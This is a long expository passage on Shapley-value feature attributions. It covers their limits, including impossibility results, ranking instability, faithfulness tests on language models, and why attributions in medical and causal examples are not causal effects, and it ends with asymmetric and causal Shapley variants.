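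One experiment used the attributions to judge whether raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. To find the correct answers, the researchers made 20 copies of each example, changed one input by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on the copies.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients and two other local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image results are weaker evidence against Shapley values themselves, because the software estimated each pixel's Shapley value by hiding whole groups of pixels.

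The experiments included no text, time series or transformers. They also tested small changes to the input, whereas a Shapley value is based on comparing the model's output with and without an input. A failure on this test means the values don't support a common use, though the software may still have computed them correctly.

### Restricted model classes and discrete tokens

One objection to the theorem is that it covers too large a class of models. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine how much this matters in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. What a user already knows about a model, including its prediction for the case at hand, limits which models are possible. They call an explanation informative if it narrows these to a class that is less able to fit random labels. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative if the user knows only that the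 model is a decision tree, but informative if the user also knows that the tree is shallow.

With 20 inputs, SHAP gives 20 equations in more than a million unknown average scores, one for each nonempty coalition of inputs. If the class of possible models is rich, a model can satisfy these equations and still behave almost arbitrarily elsewhere. The same 20 values are more useful when the user knows something that narrows the class. For a large transformer, users rarely have a guarantee as strong as "the tree is shallow", so this approach helps less where people most want explanations.

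The construction in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't need much complexity, since none of the heart-rate models has more than two straight segments. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) nevertheless describes the theorem's models as complex, and offers an impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs.

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to tokens as stated, because tokens are discrete and there is no small interval around a word like "good". They say the same proof would work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. But a token that is either present or absent has only two values, and if it is the only player, its Shapley value equals its leave-one-out effect.

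With two tokens, this guarantee no longer holds. The earlier two-word games had identical Shapley values but different leave-one-out effects. A token's Shapley value and leave-one-out effect can even have opposite signs. If a and b score 3 each alone and 2 together, both have a Shapley value of 1, but deleting either one raises the score by 1. A network can easily produce such scores, so the attributions alone don't determine the effect of a deletion here either.

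Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an even smaller example of a misleading ranking. Their model has two inputs, each 0 or 1:

| | Second input is 0 | Second input is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First input is 0** | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| **First input is 1** | 1 | 1 |

In the case to explain, both inputs are 1. Changing the second input leaves the output at 1, while changing the first raises it to 1.5. With all four combinations equally likely, the coalition scores are 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with the first input known, 1.25 with the second known and 1 with both. The first input therefore adds 0.25 when added first and subtracts 0.25 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0. The second input gets all the credit, 0.25, although only the first can change this output on its own.

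The inputs in this example are independent, so the marginal and conditional versions agree and correlation can't be the cause. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the usual value function is at fault. They propose one based on logical explanations, which are sets of inputs that guarantee the prediction when held fixed. If a coalition scored 1 when it guaranteed the prediction and 0 otherwise, the first input would receive 1 and the second 0. These values would reflect which inputs can change this output, but would no longer explain how the output differs from its average.

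### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on the relevant changes. They prove that this works for checking whether a change in an input can move the output by more than ε, if the output can't change faster than a known rate L. With n randomly chosen test values within a distance δ, the method raises no false alarms and detects a sensitive input with a probability of at least

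$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For an output change of 1%, an input change of 5% and a rate of 1, the fraction inside the brackets is 0.4, so five runs give a 92% chance of detection. The number of runs needed rises exponentially if several inputs can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues put it at about 20,000 for ten inputs.

Running the model once on a 200-token text and once with each token deleted gives all 200 leave-one-out effects in 201 runs. A stable estimate of the Shapley values usually takes far more. Testing the deletion of every pair of tokens would take another 19,900 runs. Testing 20 alternatives to one word takes only 20 runs beyond the one on the original text. Shapley values can still suggest which words to try, particularly when deleting a word alone has little effect because other words carry the same information, but measuring the effect of a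 change requires running the model on the changed text.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) is a more recent result with a similar name, but it addresses a different problem. It proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it follows the order of importance in a given model, stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce, and complete if it has no ties. "Complete" here does not mean that the attributions add up to the score.

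Suppose two training runs produce one model in which input j is more important than input k and another in which k is more important than j. A complete ranking must place one input above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models, so the ranking must be unfaithful to one of them. Caraker and colleagues verified this proof by computer, and its logic is sound. But the result follows almost immediately from the assumption that the two models disagree, because no single ranking can match two different rankings, whether they come from Shapley values or from any other method.

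The result therefore does not limit explanations of one particular model. In the earlier example of two inputs that are always equal, one training run could produce f = x₁ and another f = x₂. The models make the same predictions on all real data, but the marginal Shapley values attribute the first model's output only to x₁ and the second's only to x₂. Both explanations are correct, since changing x₁ alone changes the first model's output but not the second's. It would be a mistake to conclude from the first model alone that x₁ is more important in general.

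Caraker and colleagues show that this mistake is easy to make. They trained 50 boosted-tree models on measurements of breast tumors and ranked the inputs by their average absolute SHAP value. The perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons between models. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair whose order changed more than 10% of the time. But in a dataset of consumer loans, none of the correlated pairs changed order, because one input in each pair was clearly more important.

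Neural networks were less stable than trees on the tumor data, with 87% of pairs changing order more than 10% of the time. Across repeated KernelSHAP runs on one fixed network with different background samples, only 11% of pairs changed order that often, so sampling error explains little of the difference.

The proposed remedy is to average the importance scores over at least 25 models. In simulated data this reduced the rate of order changes to below 1%, but for the perimeter and area of the tumor nuclei the rate was still 30% at 25 models. It fell to zero at 50, which probably means little, since Caraker and colleagues had only 50 models and every average of 50 therefore used the same ones. An averaged ranking also describes what a training procedure tends to produce, so it may be wrong about the model a bank or hospital uses.

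The evidence for transformers is thin. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small encoder, five times on movie reviews and measured how much attention each token received. Which token received more attention differed between models in 14.5% of neighboring pairs, including "not" and "bad". With five models, one that differs from the rest is enough to pass the 10% threshold. Attention scores are also not Shapley values. Caraker and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

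*Signal or noise?* offers a closer parallel in time-series data, comparing attribution maps from networks that classify electrocardiograms. The networks were all accurate, but maps from different training seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52. A doctor who looked at one map could easily mistake a quirk of one training run for a feature of the heartbeat.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attribution methods with both completeness and linearity can fail to reveal how a model responds to changes in its input. Caraker and colleagues also describe this theorem as proving that the two properties can't coexist, but SHAP and other methods have both.

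### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers usually compare attribution methods with tests that alter the input. A deletion test removes tokens from the highest attribution to the lowest and records the model's score after each step. The faster the score falls, the better the ranking. An insertion test starts with every token absent and adds them back in the same order, so a good ranking makes the score rise quickly. The area under the resulting curve summarizes each test in one number.

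For "not good film", the choice of test can decide which attribution method does better. The classifier's verdict is negative, so the most important token is the one that lowers the score most. The Shapley values of "not", "good" and "film" are −2.5, 0.5 and 0, which gives the ranking "not", "film", "good". Their leave-one-out effects are −4, −1 and 0, which gives "not", "good", "film".

| Tokens removed or added | Deletion, Shapley order | Deletion, leave-one-out order | Insertion, Shapley order | Insertion, leave-one-out order |
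|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

In the deletion test, the Shapley order moves the score further from the negative verdict than the leave-one-out order does, because it removes "not" while "good" is still in the text. In the insertion test, the leave-one-out order reaches the negative verdict sooner. Which ranking does better depends on the particular partial texts the model scores during each test.

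A good result shows that removing or adding the top tokens together has a large effect on this model, with this way of making tokens absent. It doesn't show that the sizes of the attributions are right, since any numbers that rank the tokens in the same order would give the same result. It also doesn't show the effect of changing one token by itself. The Shapley order did best in the deletion test above even though the value for "good" has the wrong sign for predicting the effect of changing that token alone. Each curve also uses only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ coalitions, many of them unlike any text in the training data.

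A token can have a large effect on the model's output even if it is unrelated to the target the model is meant to predict. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists deletion-type scores among the measures that credit suppressor variables, which are inputs that have no statistical association with the target but that a model can use to cancel noise in another input. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, a second records only the noise, and the model subtracts the second reading from the first. Removing the second reading changes the output, so a deletion test correctly marks it as important to the model, although on its own it carries no information about the signal.

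For generated text, the test also has to measure what the attributions explain. Nguyen recommends altering only the parts of the input that can receive credit, keeping the rest fixed, and measuring the same score as before. If the attributions explain how the prompt led to "noir" with "Le chien est" fixed, the test should delete words only from the prompt, then recompute the probability of "noir". Letting the model write a new translation after each deletion would not test those attributions.

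### How the number of retained words distorts the results

Some newer tests use the values of the attributions, not just their order. Two of them, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, treat each token's score, which lies between 0 and 1, as a probability. Soft-NS measures sufficiency. It keeps each token's vector with that probability, otherwise sets it to zero, and checks how close the model's output stays to the original. A result of 0 means the output is no closer than with a blank input. Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness by removing each token with that probability and checking how far the output moves.

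Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method can do well on Soft-NS just by giving high scores to everything, because more of the text then survives. They measured this with the language model Llama on movie reviews:

| Method | Expected number of words kept | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
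| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, which is Huang and Chan's own and also keeps many words.

To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, squaring the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the average from 0.5 to about 0.36 without changing the order. They repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and use the area under the curve.

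After the correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral. They averaged 0.427 over five datasets on one model and 0.365 on the other, while the best methods reached 0.505 and 0.467. On comprehensiveness, several established methods still did worse than random scores. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above about half of the text.

Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but its clearer lead, 0.919 against 0.887 for the runner-up, depends on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where scores are several times as large as on the others. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 on the same model, slightly below attention and Value Zeroing, both at 0.57.

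No method in this comparison uses Shapley values, but the same distortion could affect them. Shapley values can be negative or greater than 1, so an analyst has to rescale them to use them as probabilities, and the choice of scale determines how many words remain in the input.

### Comparisons on language models

No method consistently wins the direct comparisons between Shapley-based methods and others on language models. In the tests described earlier, a simple regression usually did at least as well as Local Shapley, and SLALOM predicted the effects of small deletions better than SHAP but didn't rank tokens better.

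Newer methods for decoders often use the model's internal calculations instead of coalitions. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) combine the influence of tokens on each other across layers, second derivatives of the output, and the information lost when a token is masked. The second derivatives are meant to capture some of the curvature and interaction that a simple gradient misses. Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA is consistently more faithful than existing methods across several models and datasets, and that it agrees better with human annotations.

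The Shapley values' agreement with annotators is weaker evidence about how the input words affect the model, because a person would mark "not good" as the reason for a negative verdict even if the classifier had reacted only to "not".

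## Why an attribution is not an effect in the world

Suppose an analyst has estimated a model's Shapley values without error and has confirmed, by editing a patient's record and rerunning the model, that the mention of a drug raises the predicted risk of death. The drug may still save lives, because the attributions and the reruns describe only the model's output. That output can depend on the mention of the drug for reasons unrelated to the drug's effect on the patient.

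### Intervening on a program's inputs

The closest link between Shapley values and causation is the argument that Janzing and colleagues give for the marginal version. It begins with an ordinary problem in causal inference. Three variables, X₁, X₂ and X₃, share a hidden common cause, and each of them affects an outcome Y. Setting X₁ to x₁ by hand leaves the other two as they were, so the average of Y has to use their ordinary joint distribution, not their distribution in past cases where X₁ happened to equal x₁:

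$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_1=x_1)]=\sum_{x_2,x_3}\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_1,x_2,x_3]\;p(x_2,x_3)$$

Janzing and colleagues then apply the same reasoning to the inputs of a trained model. If Ŷ is the model's output and an experimenter overwrites the inputs in S while the rest keep their usual distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S;X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The right side is the marginal value function. A marginal Shapley value is therefore an average of causal effects, but they are effects of a number in the input on the model's output.

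The derivation requires no assumptions about causes outside the computer. It holds whether the drug prevents death, causes it or does neither, so it can't show which is true.

In one of their experiments, they randomly chose four measurements from a smartphone dataset on human activity and fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three. The model's coefficients give the correct attributions, and over 1,000 runs the marginal Shapley values came closer to these than the conditional ones did. But the measurements are related because they all reflect what the wearer was doing, so an attribution can be exactly right about this model even if changing one measurement would not change another.

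### A drug that seems to raise the death rate

The same problem is more dangerous in health records. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a severe form of an illness, and doctors mostly treat those patients.

| | Share treated | Death rate if treated | Death rate if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Mild | 20% | 5% | 10% |

Treatment lowers the death rate by 10 points in severe cases and by 5 points in mild ones, so its average effect is −7.5 points.

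A model that sees treatment but not severity learns something else. Of the treated patients, 80% are severe, compared with 20% of the untreated. The most accurate predictions it can make are

$$\text{treated: } 0.8\times 40\%+0.2\times 5\%=33\%$$

$$\text{untreated: } 0.2\times 50\%+0.8\times 10\%=18\%$$

Half of the patients receive treatment, so the average prediction is 25.5%. With only one input, the Shapley value is the prediction minus this average, which is +7.5 points for a treated patient. The sign is the opposite of the true effect. (The matching size is a coincidence. The Shapley value compares a treated patient with an average one, while the gap between treated and untreated predictions is 15 points.)

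Severity is a confounder here, since it leads to both treatment and death. The model correctly predicts more deaths among treated patients, and the Shapley value correctly describes how the model uses the treatment entry. But acting on that value would be a mistake. If the hospital stopped treating the patients it now treats, the model's prediction for them would fall from 33% to 18%, but their actual death rate would rise to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

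Giving the model the severity of each case helps, but how much depends on the value function. These are the attributions, in percentage points, for a severe patient who received treatment and has a predicted risk of 40%:

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | −4.0 | +2.75 |
| Severity | +18.5 | +11.75 |

The marginal version now has the right sign for treatment. Its score with only treatment present is 22.5%, which is the death rate the hospital would see if it treated everyone. The formula for setting X₁ by hand also holds for actual deaths here because severity is the only confounder and the model includes it. The conditional version still starts from 33% because treated patients are more likely to be severe cases.

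Even the marginal values need careful interpretation. The drug lowers a severe patient's risk by 10 points, but its Shapley value is a reduction of only 4 because it compares treatment with a mixture of treated and untreated patients. The value for severity depends partly on a score of 45%, which assumes that half of severe patients receive the drug, when 80% do. The agreement in sign also depends on the model including every confounder, and an analyst can seldom be sure of that because records rarely contain everything a doctor noticed.

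### Later results and changing treatments

Adding some inputs to a model can hide a real effect. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets an antibiotic, which rules out confounding. By the third day, the infection has cleared in 80% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones. Whether or not they had the antibiotic, 5% of the patients whose infection has cleared die, compared with 30% of the others. The overall death rate is therefore 10% with the antibiotic and 20% without it.

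If the antibiotic is a model's only input, its Shapley value for a treated patient is −5 points, the difference between the predicted 10% and the average of 15%. If the test result from day three is also an input, the model's prediction no longer depends on the antibiotic. For a treated patient whose infection has cleared, the model predicts 5%. The marginal Shapley values are then 0 for the antibiotic and −10 for the test, while the conditional values are −2.5 and −7.5. Someone reading either explanation could conclude that the antibiotic hardly mattered, although it halved the death rate.

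The test result is a mediator. *A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments* (Schwartz, Steele and colleagues, 2022) separates a variable's total effect, which includes its effects through mediators, from its direct effect, which excludes them. The antibiotic's total effect is −10 points and its direct effect is zero. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe it needs the total effect.

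Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, predicted whether a cycle of fertility treatment would lead to a live birth. The woman's age had the largest average absolute SHAP value, 0.494, followed by embryo quality at 0.451. But age affects the outcome partly through the embryos, so some of its effect may appear under embryo quality. The quality variable also combines the embryos' grades with the number transferred, which is partly a medical decision. Its attribution therefore can't show how improving the embryos alone would change the chance of a live birth.

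In a sequence, one entry can be both a mediator and a confounder. Suppose doctors use the day-three result to decide who needs a second drug. The result is a mediator for the first drug, which helped to produce it. It is also a confounder for the second, because it influences both the prescription and the risk of death. If the model's input omits the result, the second drug can look harmful, as the treatment did when severity was missing. Including the result shifts some of the first drug's attribution to the test.

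No single choice of inputs solves both problems, which arise whenever doctors adjust a dose, order another test and adjust again. A transformer that reads the whole record has all the later results, so it tends to give too little credit to early treatments. Conditional Shapley values don't avoid the problems either, because they average over coalitions with and without the test result. Each drug's value therefore mixes comparisons that have one problem with comparisons that have the other.

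Researchers in causal inference usually choose a separate set of variables to control for, called an adjustment set, for each effect they want to estimate. Schwartz and colleagues warn against the "Table 2 fallacy", which is to present a variable's association with an outcome as a causal effect without finding the proper adjustment set for that variable. Readers can easily make the same mistake with a chart of Shapley values for all the inputs of one model.

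### Attributions that reflect how records are made

Some of the patterns a model learns come from how people collect the data. The UK Biobank records behind Delphi-2M, a disease-prediction transformer, combine hospital data, family doctors' notes, registries and patients' own reports, but not every source is available for every person. Shmatko and colleagues found that Delphi-2M had learned these gaps. Hospitals record 93% of septicaemia diagnoses, and the model's predicted septicaemia rate is eight times as high for people who have any other hospital data as for people who have none. The SHAP values show the same pattern, with diseases from the same source having more influence on each other. A diagnosis may therefore receive credit partly because it shows that a person's hospital records are in the dataset.

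Recruitment causes another distortion. Nobody in the UK Biobank died before joining it, so mortality in the data jumps from zero when people join. Shmatko and colleagues warn that a model can wrongly attribute this jump to unrelated facts recorded at recruitment.

They also found that the influence between two diseases was often about equally strong in both directions, and they trace this to how the model represents diseases that occur close together. Causal effects have no such tendency, so the symmetry is another reason to read the values as associations.

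In *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, a deep-learning model for hypertension gave high SHAP values to some blood pressure drugs, probably because the patients taking them already had hypertension but their records lacked the diagnosis code. When the researchers removed these patients and retrained the model, its score for ranking patients by risk, on which 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.924 to 0.922. The attributions were useful for finding an error in the data, but reading them causally would have meant concluding that the drugs cause the condition they treat. For heart attacks, one of the top predictors was an assessment of the patient's risk of falling, which possibly stood in for old age and frailty.

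### Breakfast, glucose and diabetes

The examples so far involve hidden causes, mediators and gaps in the data. A causal reading can also fail when the model is as accurate as possible and sees every relevant variable. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example with only two inputs. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The glucose reading G follows the equation

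$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, and breakfasts have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Breakfast has no influence on diabetes in this example. Both raise glucose, which makes glucose a collider.

Take a patient with a reading of 130 after a breakfast of 100. The equation gives the following probabilities of diabetes:

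| What the model knows | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.150 |
| Carbohydrate | 0.150 |
| Glucose | 0.177 |
| Carbohydrate and glucose | 0.0004 |

With these as coalition scores, carbohydrate changes nothing if it is added first and lowers the probability by 0.177 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is about −0.09. Glucose raises the probability by 0.027 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.150 if it is added second, so its value is about −0.06. The two values add up to the whole drop from 0.15 to almost zero.

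The prediction is right. After such a large breakfast, the expected reading is 125 for a healthy patient and 165 for one with diabetes, so 130 is strong evidence that the patient is healthy. Carbohydrate's negative value is reasonable as an attribution, because without knowing how much the patient ate, the doctor couldn't tell that the reading was normal. But it would be absurd to conclude from that value that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

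Editing the breakfast entry in the model's input has a different effect from changing what the patient ate. If an analyst changes the carbohydrate entry from 100 to 0 and leaves glucose at 130, the predicted probability rises from 0.0004 to more than 0.999, because 130 is far too high for a healthy person who hasn't eaten. If the patient had really skipped breakfast, the glucose reading would have been 90, the prediction would still have been 0.0004, and the patient's health would have been the same.

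Martin and Haufe's calculation uses the conditional version, but the marginal version doesn't solve the problem. For the same equation, it gives carbohydrate about −0.23 and glucose about +0.08. Carbohydrate's attribution is even more negative because the model's output falls when that entry rises and glucose stays fixed. Like the noise-only sensor in the earlier example, the carbohydrate entry helps only by correcting another reading.

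Collider bias can also reverse the sign of a real cause's attribution. In another of Martin and Haufe's simulations, the patient has fasted, and the model's inputs are blood glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index. A high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes in this simulation, and it has a positive value when it is the only known input, but its overall Shapley values are negative. When the two sugar measurements are also known, a high body mass index partly explains why they are high, so they are weaker evidence of diabetes.

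An input that really does lower the risk could produce the same kind of chart, and Shapley values don't distinguish the two cases. In the breakfast example, people recognize the mistake because they already know how breakfast, glucose and diabetes are related. Martin and Haufe argue that data and a model trained on them don't generally contain this knowledge, so no attribution method that uses only these can be expected to remove collider bias. With unfamiliar inputs, such as the concentrations of little-studied proteins, a reader may not notice the mistake.

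### Large values for variables that cause nothing

Even the ranking of inputs by Shapley value is not a reliable guide to which ones are causes. In *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, Ma and Tourani (2020) prove that there is no general rule that causes tend to receive larger values than other variables. Their Shapley values divide up a model's predictive accuracy over many cases, not a single prediction, and their proof assumes that the model makes the best possible use of whichever variables it has.

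In one example, three independent variables, A, B and C, have equal effects on a target, T. They also affect a fourth variable, S, in the same way, and T and S each have their own random noise. S is neither a cause nor an effect of T, so changing S would not change T. Yet S gets a Shapley value of 0.255, while each of the true causes gets 0.165.

The accuracy score measures the share of the variation in T that the model explains. A alone explains 1/4 of the variation, while S alone explains 9/16 because it summarizes all three causes. S adds nothing once the model has A, B and C, but it still gets a large share because the Shapley value also averages over the many coalitions in which some causes are missing.

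Another example compares direct causes with an indirect one. A variable C influences A and B, which together determine how likely T is. T is likely when A and B have the same value and unlikely when they differ, so neither A nor B predicts T well alone. C is a good predictor of both A and B. Its attribution is 0.219, more than the combined 0.181 for A and B. This ranking is less misleading than the first, since C is a real cause of T, but it would be wrong to conclude that C acts on T more directly than A and B do.

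Ma and Tourani also claim that a variable that makes another irrelevant to predicting the target always gets the larger Shapley value. This holds for a simple chain of causes and fits the antibiotic example, in which the test result makes the antibiotic irrelevant, but it is not true in general. Their proof assumes that the other variable stays irrelevant whatever else the model knows, and a collider can break this assumption. Suppose the doctor in the breakfast example also has a blood marker that is very weakly related to diabetes. Breakfast is irrelevant to diabetes whether or not the doctor knows the marker, so by the theorem the marker should have the larger value. But breakfast is far more useful, because it helps the doctor interpret the glucose reading.

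The separate contributions behind a Shapley value contain some causal information. Ma and Tourani show that, if the data have no accidental independencies, a variable improves the prediction in every coalition only if it is a direct cause or a direct effect of the target. Under the same assumption, a single contribution of zero rules out a direct link to the target. Averaging the contributions into one number loses this information, and even the full list doesn't show which variables are causes and which are effects.

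Ma and Tourani describe the two examples as proofs that rankings can mislead, and they leave open how often this happens in practice.

### How published studies word their findings

Warnings against causal readings are easy to find. *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) lists unjustified causal interpretation among the common errors. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP software's documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, describes the temptation to use SHAP to decide which inputs to manipulate to change an outcome.

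Some applied studies repeat this warning. In *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared eight kinds of model on intensive-care records, including a transformer for tabular data, and wrote that the SHAP values "should not be interpreted causally". They also disclose that some measurements may have been taken after the admission for sepsis, so a laboratory value with a large attribution could be a result of sepsis or its treatment.

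Other wording shifts gradually from describing the model to describing the patient. *Sequential pattern transformer (SPT)* describes a GPT-style model that predicts the next diagnosis for people with type 2 diabetes. In one case, the model predicted general rehabilitation, with SHAP values of +0.70 for chronic kidney disease, +0.04 for diabetes and −0.02 for coronary atherosclerosis. The paper calls kidney disease the "primary driver" of the referral and says that the model correctly identified it as the most direct reason. The evidence it gives is that the pattern matches clinical practice.

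That is weak evidence, because a plausible medical explanation could probably be found for many other patterns too. The small negative value for atherosclerosis, for example, is explained by heart patients usually going to cardiac rehabilitation instead. The paper also suggests that clinicians could use the model to see how an intervention might change a patient's future. But adding or removing a diagnosis in the model's input is the same kind of edit as changing the breakfast entry while leaving glucose at 130, because the other entries don't change as they would in a real patient.

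Shapley values do not, in general, measure causal effects. Schwartz and colleagues make the contrary claim in the strongest terms, calling them an established method "for quantifying causal effects", but their own analysis relied on causal assumptions as well as predictive models. They studied 9,504 patients at a center for walking disorders, most of them children with cerebral palsy. Before fitting any model, they used medical knowledge to draw a causal graph with ten groups of variables and 23 main causal paths. For each question, they used the graph to find an adjustment set, fitted a separate model with those variables, and then computed Shapley values. To estimate how physical impairments affect mobility, for example, they included age and diagnosis but left out the way the patient walks, because it is a mediator.

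The study also compared one result with what happened after surgery. In the model, each degree of twist in the shinbone turns the foot by about 0.6 degrees, and each degree in the thighbone by about 0.3. Among patients who had an operation to correct one of the two bones, the corresponding changes were about 0.7 and 0.3 degrees. This is much better evidence than a plausible explanation, because surgeons had changed the bones. But it supports only this relationship, and the mechanics of leg bones are simpler than the causes of mobility or self-esteem, which the study also analyzes.

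The causal claims depend on the graph being correct. Schwartz and colleagues could test few of its implications, and many of those they tested held by definition. They acknowledge that factors such as pain and cognition are missing. All the physical impairments go into the same model, so if one causes another, its Shapley value leaves out that part of its effect. Schwartz and colleagues add that the values don't necessarily predict the results of treatment. For example, after a surgeon straightens a patient's thighbone, the patient may compensate by turning the pelvis, which could cancel half of the correction.

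Their Shapley values therefore present effects that the graph and the adjustment sets had already made causal, if the graph is right. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD*, a study of people with fatty liver disease, builds the causal step into the value function. Its players are five components of metabolic syndrome, such as a large waist and high blood pressure. A coalition's score is the estimated change in the risk of liver scarring from having all its components together. The Shapley formula then divides an estimated causal effect instead of a prediction. This makes the intended meaning of the numbers clear, but the estimates still depend on having measured the confounders. The study also observed each person at only one point in time, so it can't show whether the components came before the scarring.

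## Shapley values that use causal knowledge

An analyst can build causal knowledge into Shapley values in several ways. One is to put the causal step into the value function, as in the liver study. The analyst can also restrict the orders in which players arrive, or give credit to the links in a causal graph instead of its variables.

The antibiotic trial from the last section, in which a coin toss decided who got the drug, is a small enough example for comparing the proposals. The predictions of the model that also takes the day-three infection result as an input do not depend on the drug. For a treated patient whose infection has cleared, this model predicts a 5% risk of death, 10 percentage points below the average of 15%.

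In a second hypothetical hospital, doctors wait for the day-three result and then prescribe a vitamin pill that has no effect on survival. They give it to two thirds of the patients whose infection has cleared and a quarter of the rest. Half of all patients therefore get the pill, and the infection has cleared in 80% of those who get it and 40% of those who don't. The data and the model are the same as in the antibiotic trial, so a method that uses only these must give the pill and the antibiotic the same attribution. The marginal version gives each 0, and the conditional version gives each −2.5.

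### Letting causes arrive first

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function but let the analyst give each order π its own weight w(π):

$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\big[v(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\})-v(P_i(\pi))\big]$$

The weights sum to one. The "distal" version gives equal weight to every order that places all known causes before their effects, and zero weight to the rest. The antibiotic therefore comes before the infection result. Adding the antibiotic lowers the expected prediction from 15% to 10%, and adding the result lowers it to 5%, so each gets −5 points. The vitamin pill comes after the result and gets 0. A "proximate" version places effects before their causes, which would also give the antibiotic 0.

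The method works with partial causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and required only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight inputs. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. Its asymmetric value was larger because sex helps predict later inputs such as marital status, occupation and working hours.

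They also used the weights to test for discrimination in two simulated sets of college admissions. In the first, gender affected admission only through the choice of department. In the second, men also benefited from referrals that the data left out. Admission rates were almost the same in the two sets, at 62% for men and 38% for women in the first and 64% and 36% in the second. With department placed before gender, gender's value vanished in the first set but not in the second. However, gender could get a value without any discrimination if an unrecorded factor such as motivation affected both the choice of department and admission, because department would then be a collider.

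Restricting the orders can also change the attributions when neither feature affects the other. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent coin tosses is heads. When the output is 1, each toss has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first toss precedes the second, their asymmetric values are 0 and 1/2.

### Setting the real variables

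Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues propose, keep all orders and change the value function instead:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]$$

Janzing and colleagues applied the do-operator to the program's inputs, but here it applies to the real variables, so the variables that aren't set respond as they would in the world. Giving everyone the antibiotic clears more infections and lowers the expected prediction from 15% to 10%, while giving everyone the vitamin pill doesn't change it. The antibiotic therefore gets −2.5 percentage points and the pill gets 0.

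The change that a player makes on arrival also splits into two parts. Let P be the players ahead of i and R those still absent. Then

$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}[f(x_P,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_P)]-\mathbb{E}[f(x_P,X_i,X_R)\mid do(x_P)]$$

$$\text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}[f(x_P,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_P,x_i)]-\mathbb{E}[f(x_P,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_P)]$$

The direct part comes from the model's use of the input itself, and the indirect part from how the other variables respond. The antibiotic's −2.5 is entirely indirect. Marginal Shapley values contain only direct parts.

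The analyst only has to sort the variables into ordered groups and state, for each group, whether its members are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect each other. A complete causal graph isn't needed. For example, if obesity and sleep apnea are correlated because of a shared genetic cause, setting one would not change the other, but it would if each makes the other worse. The software package *shapr* (2025) computes both asymmetric and causal Shapley values from this kind of input.

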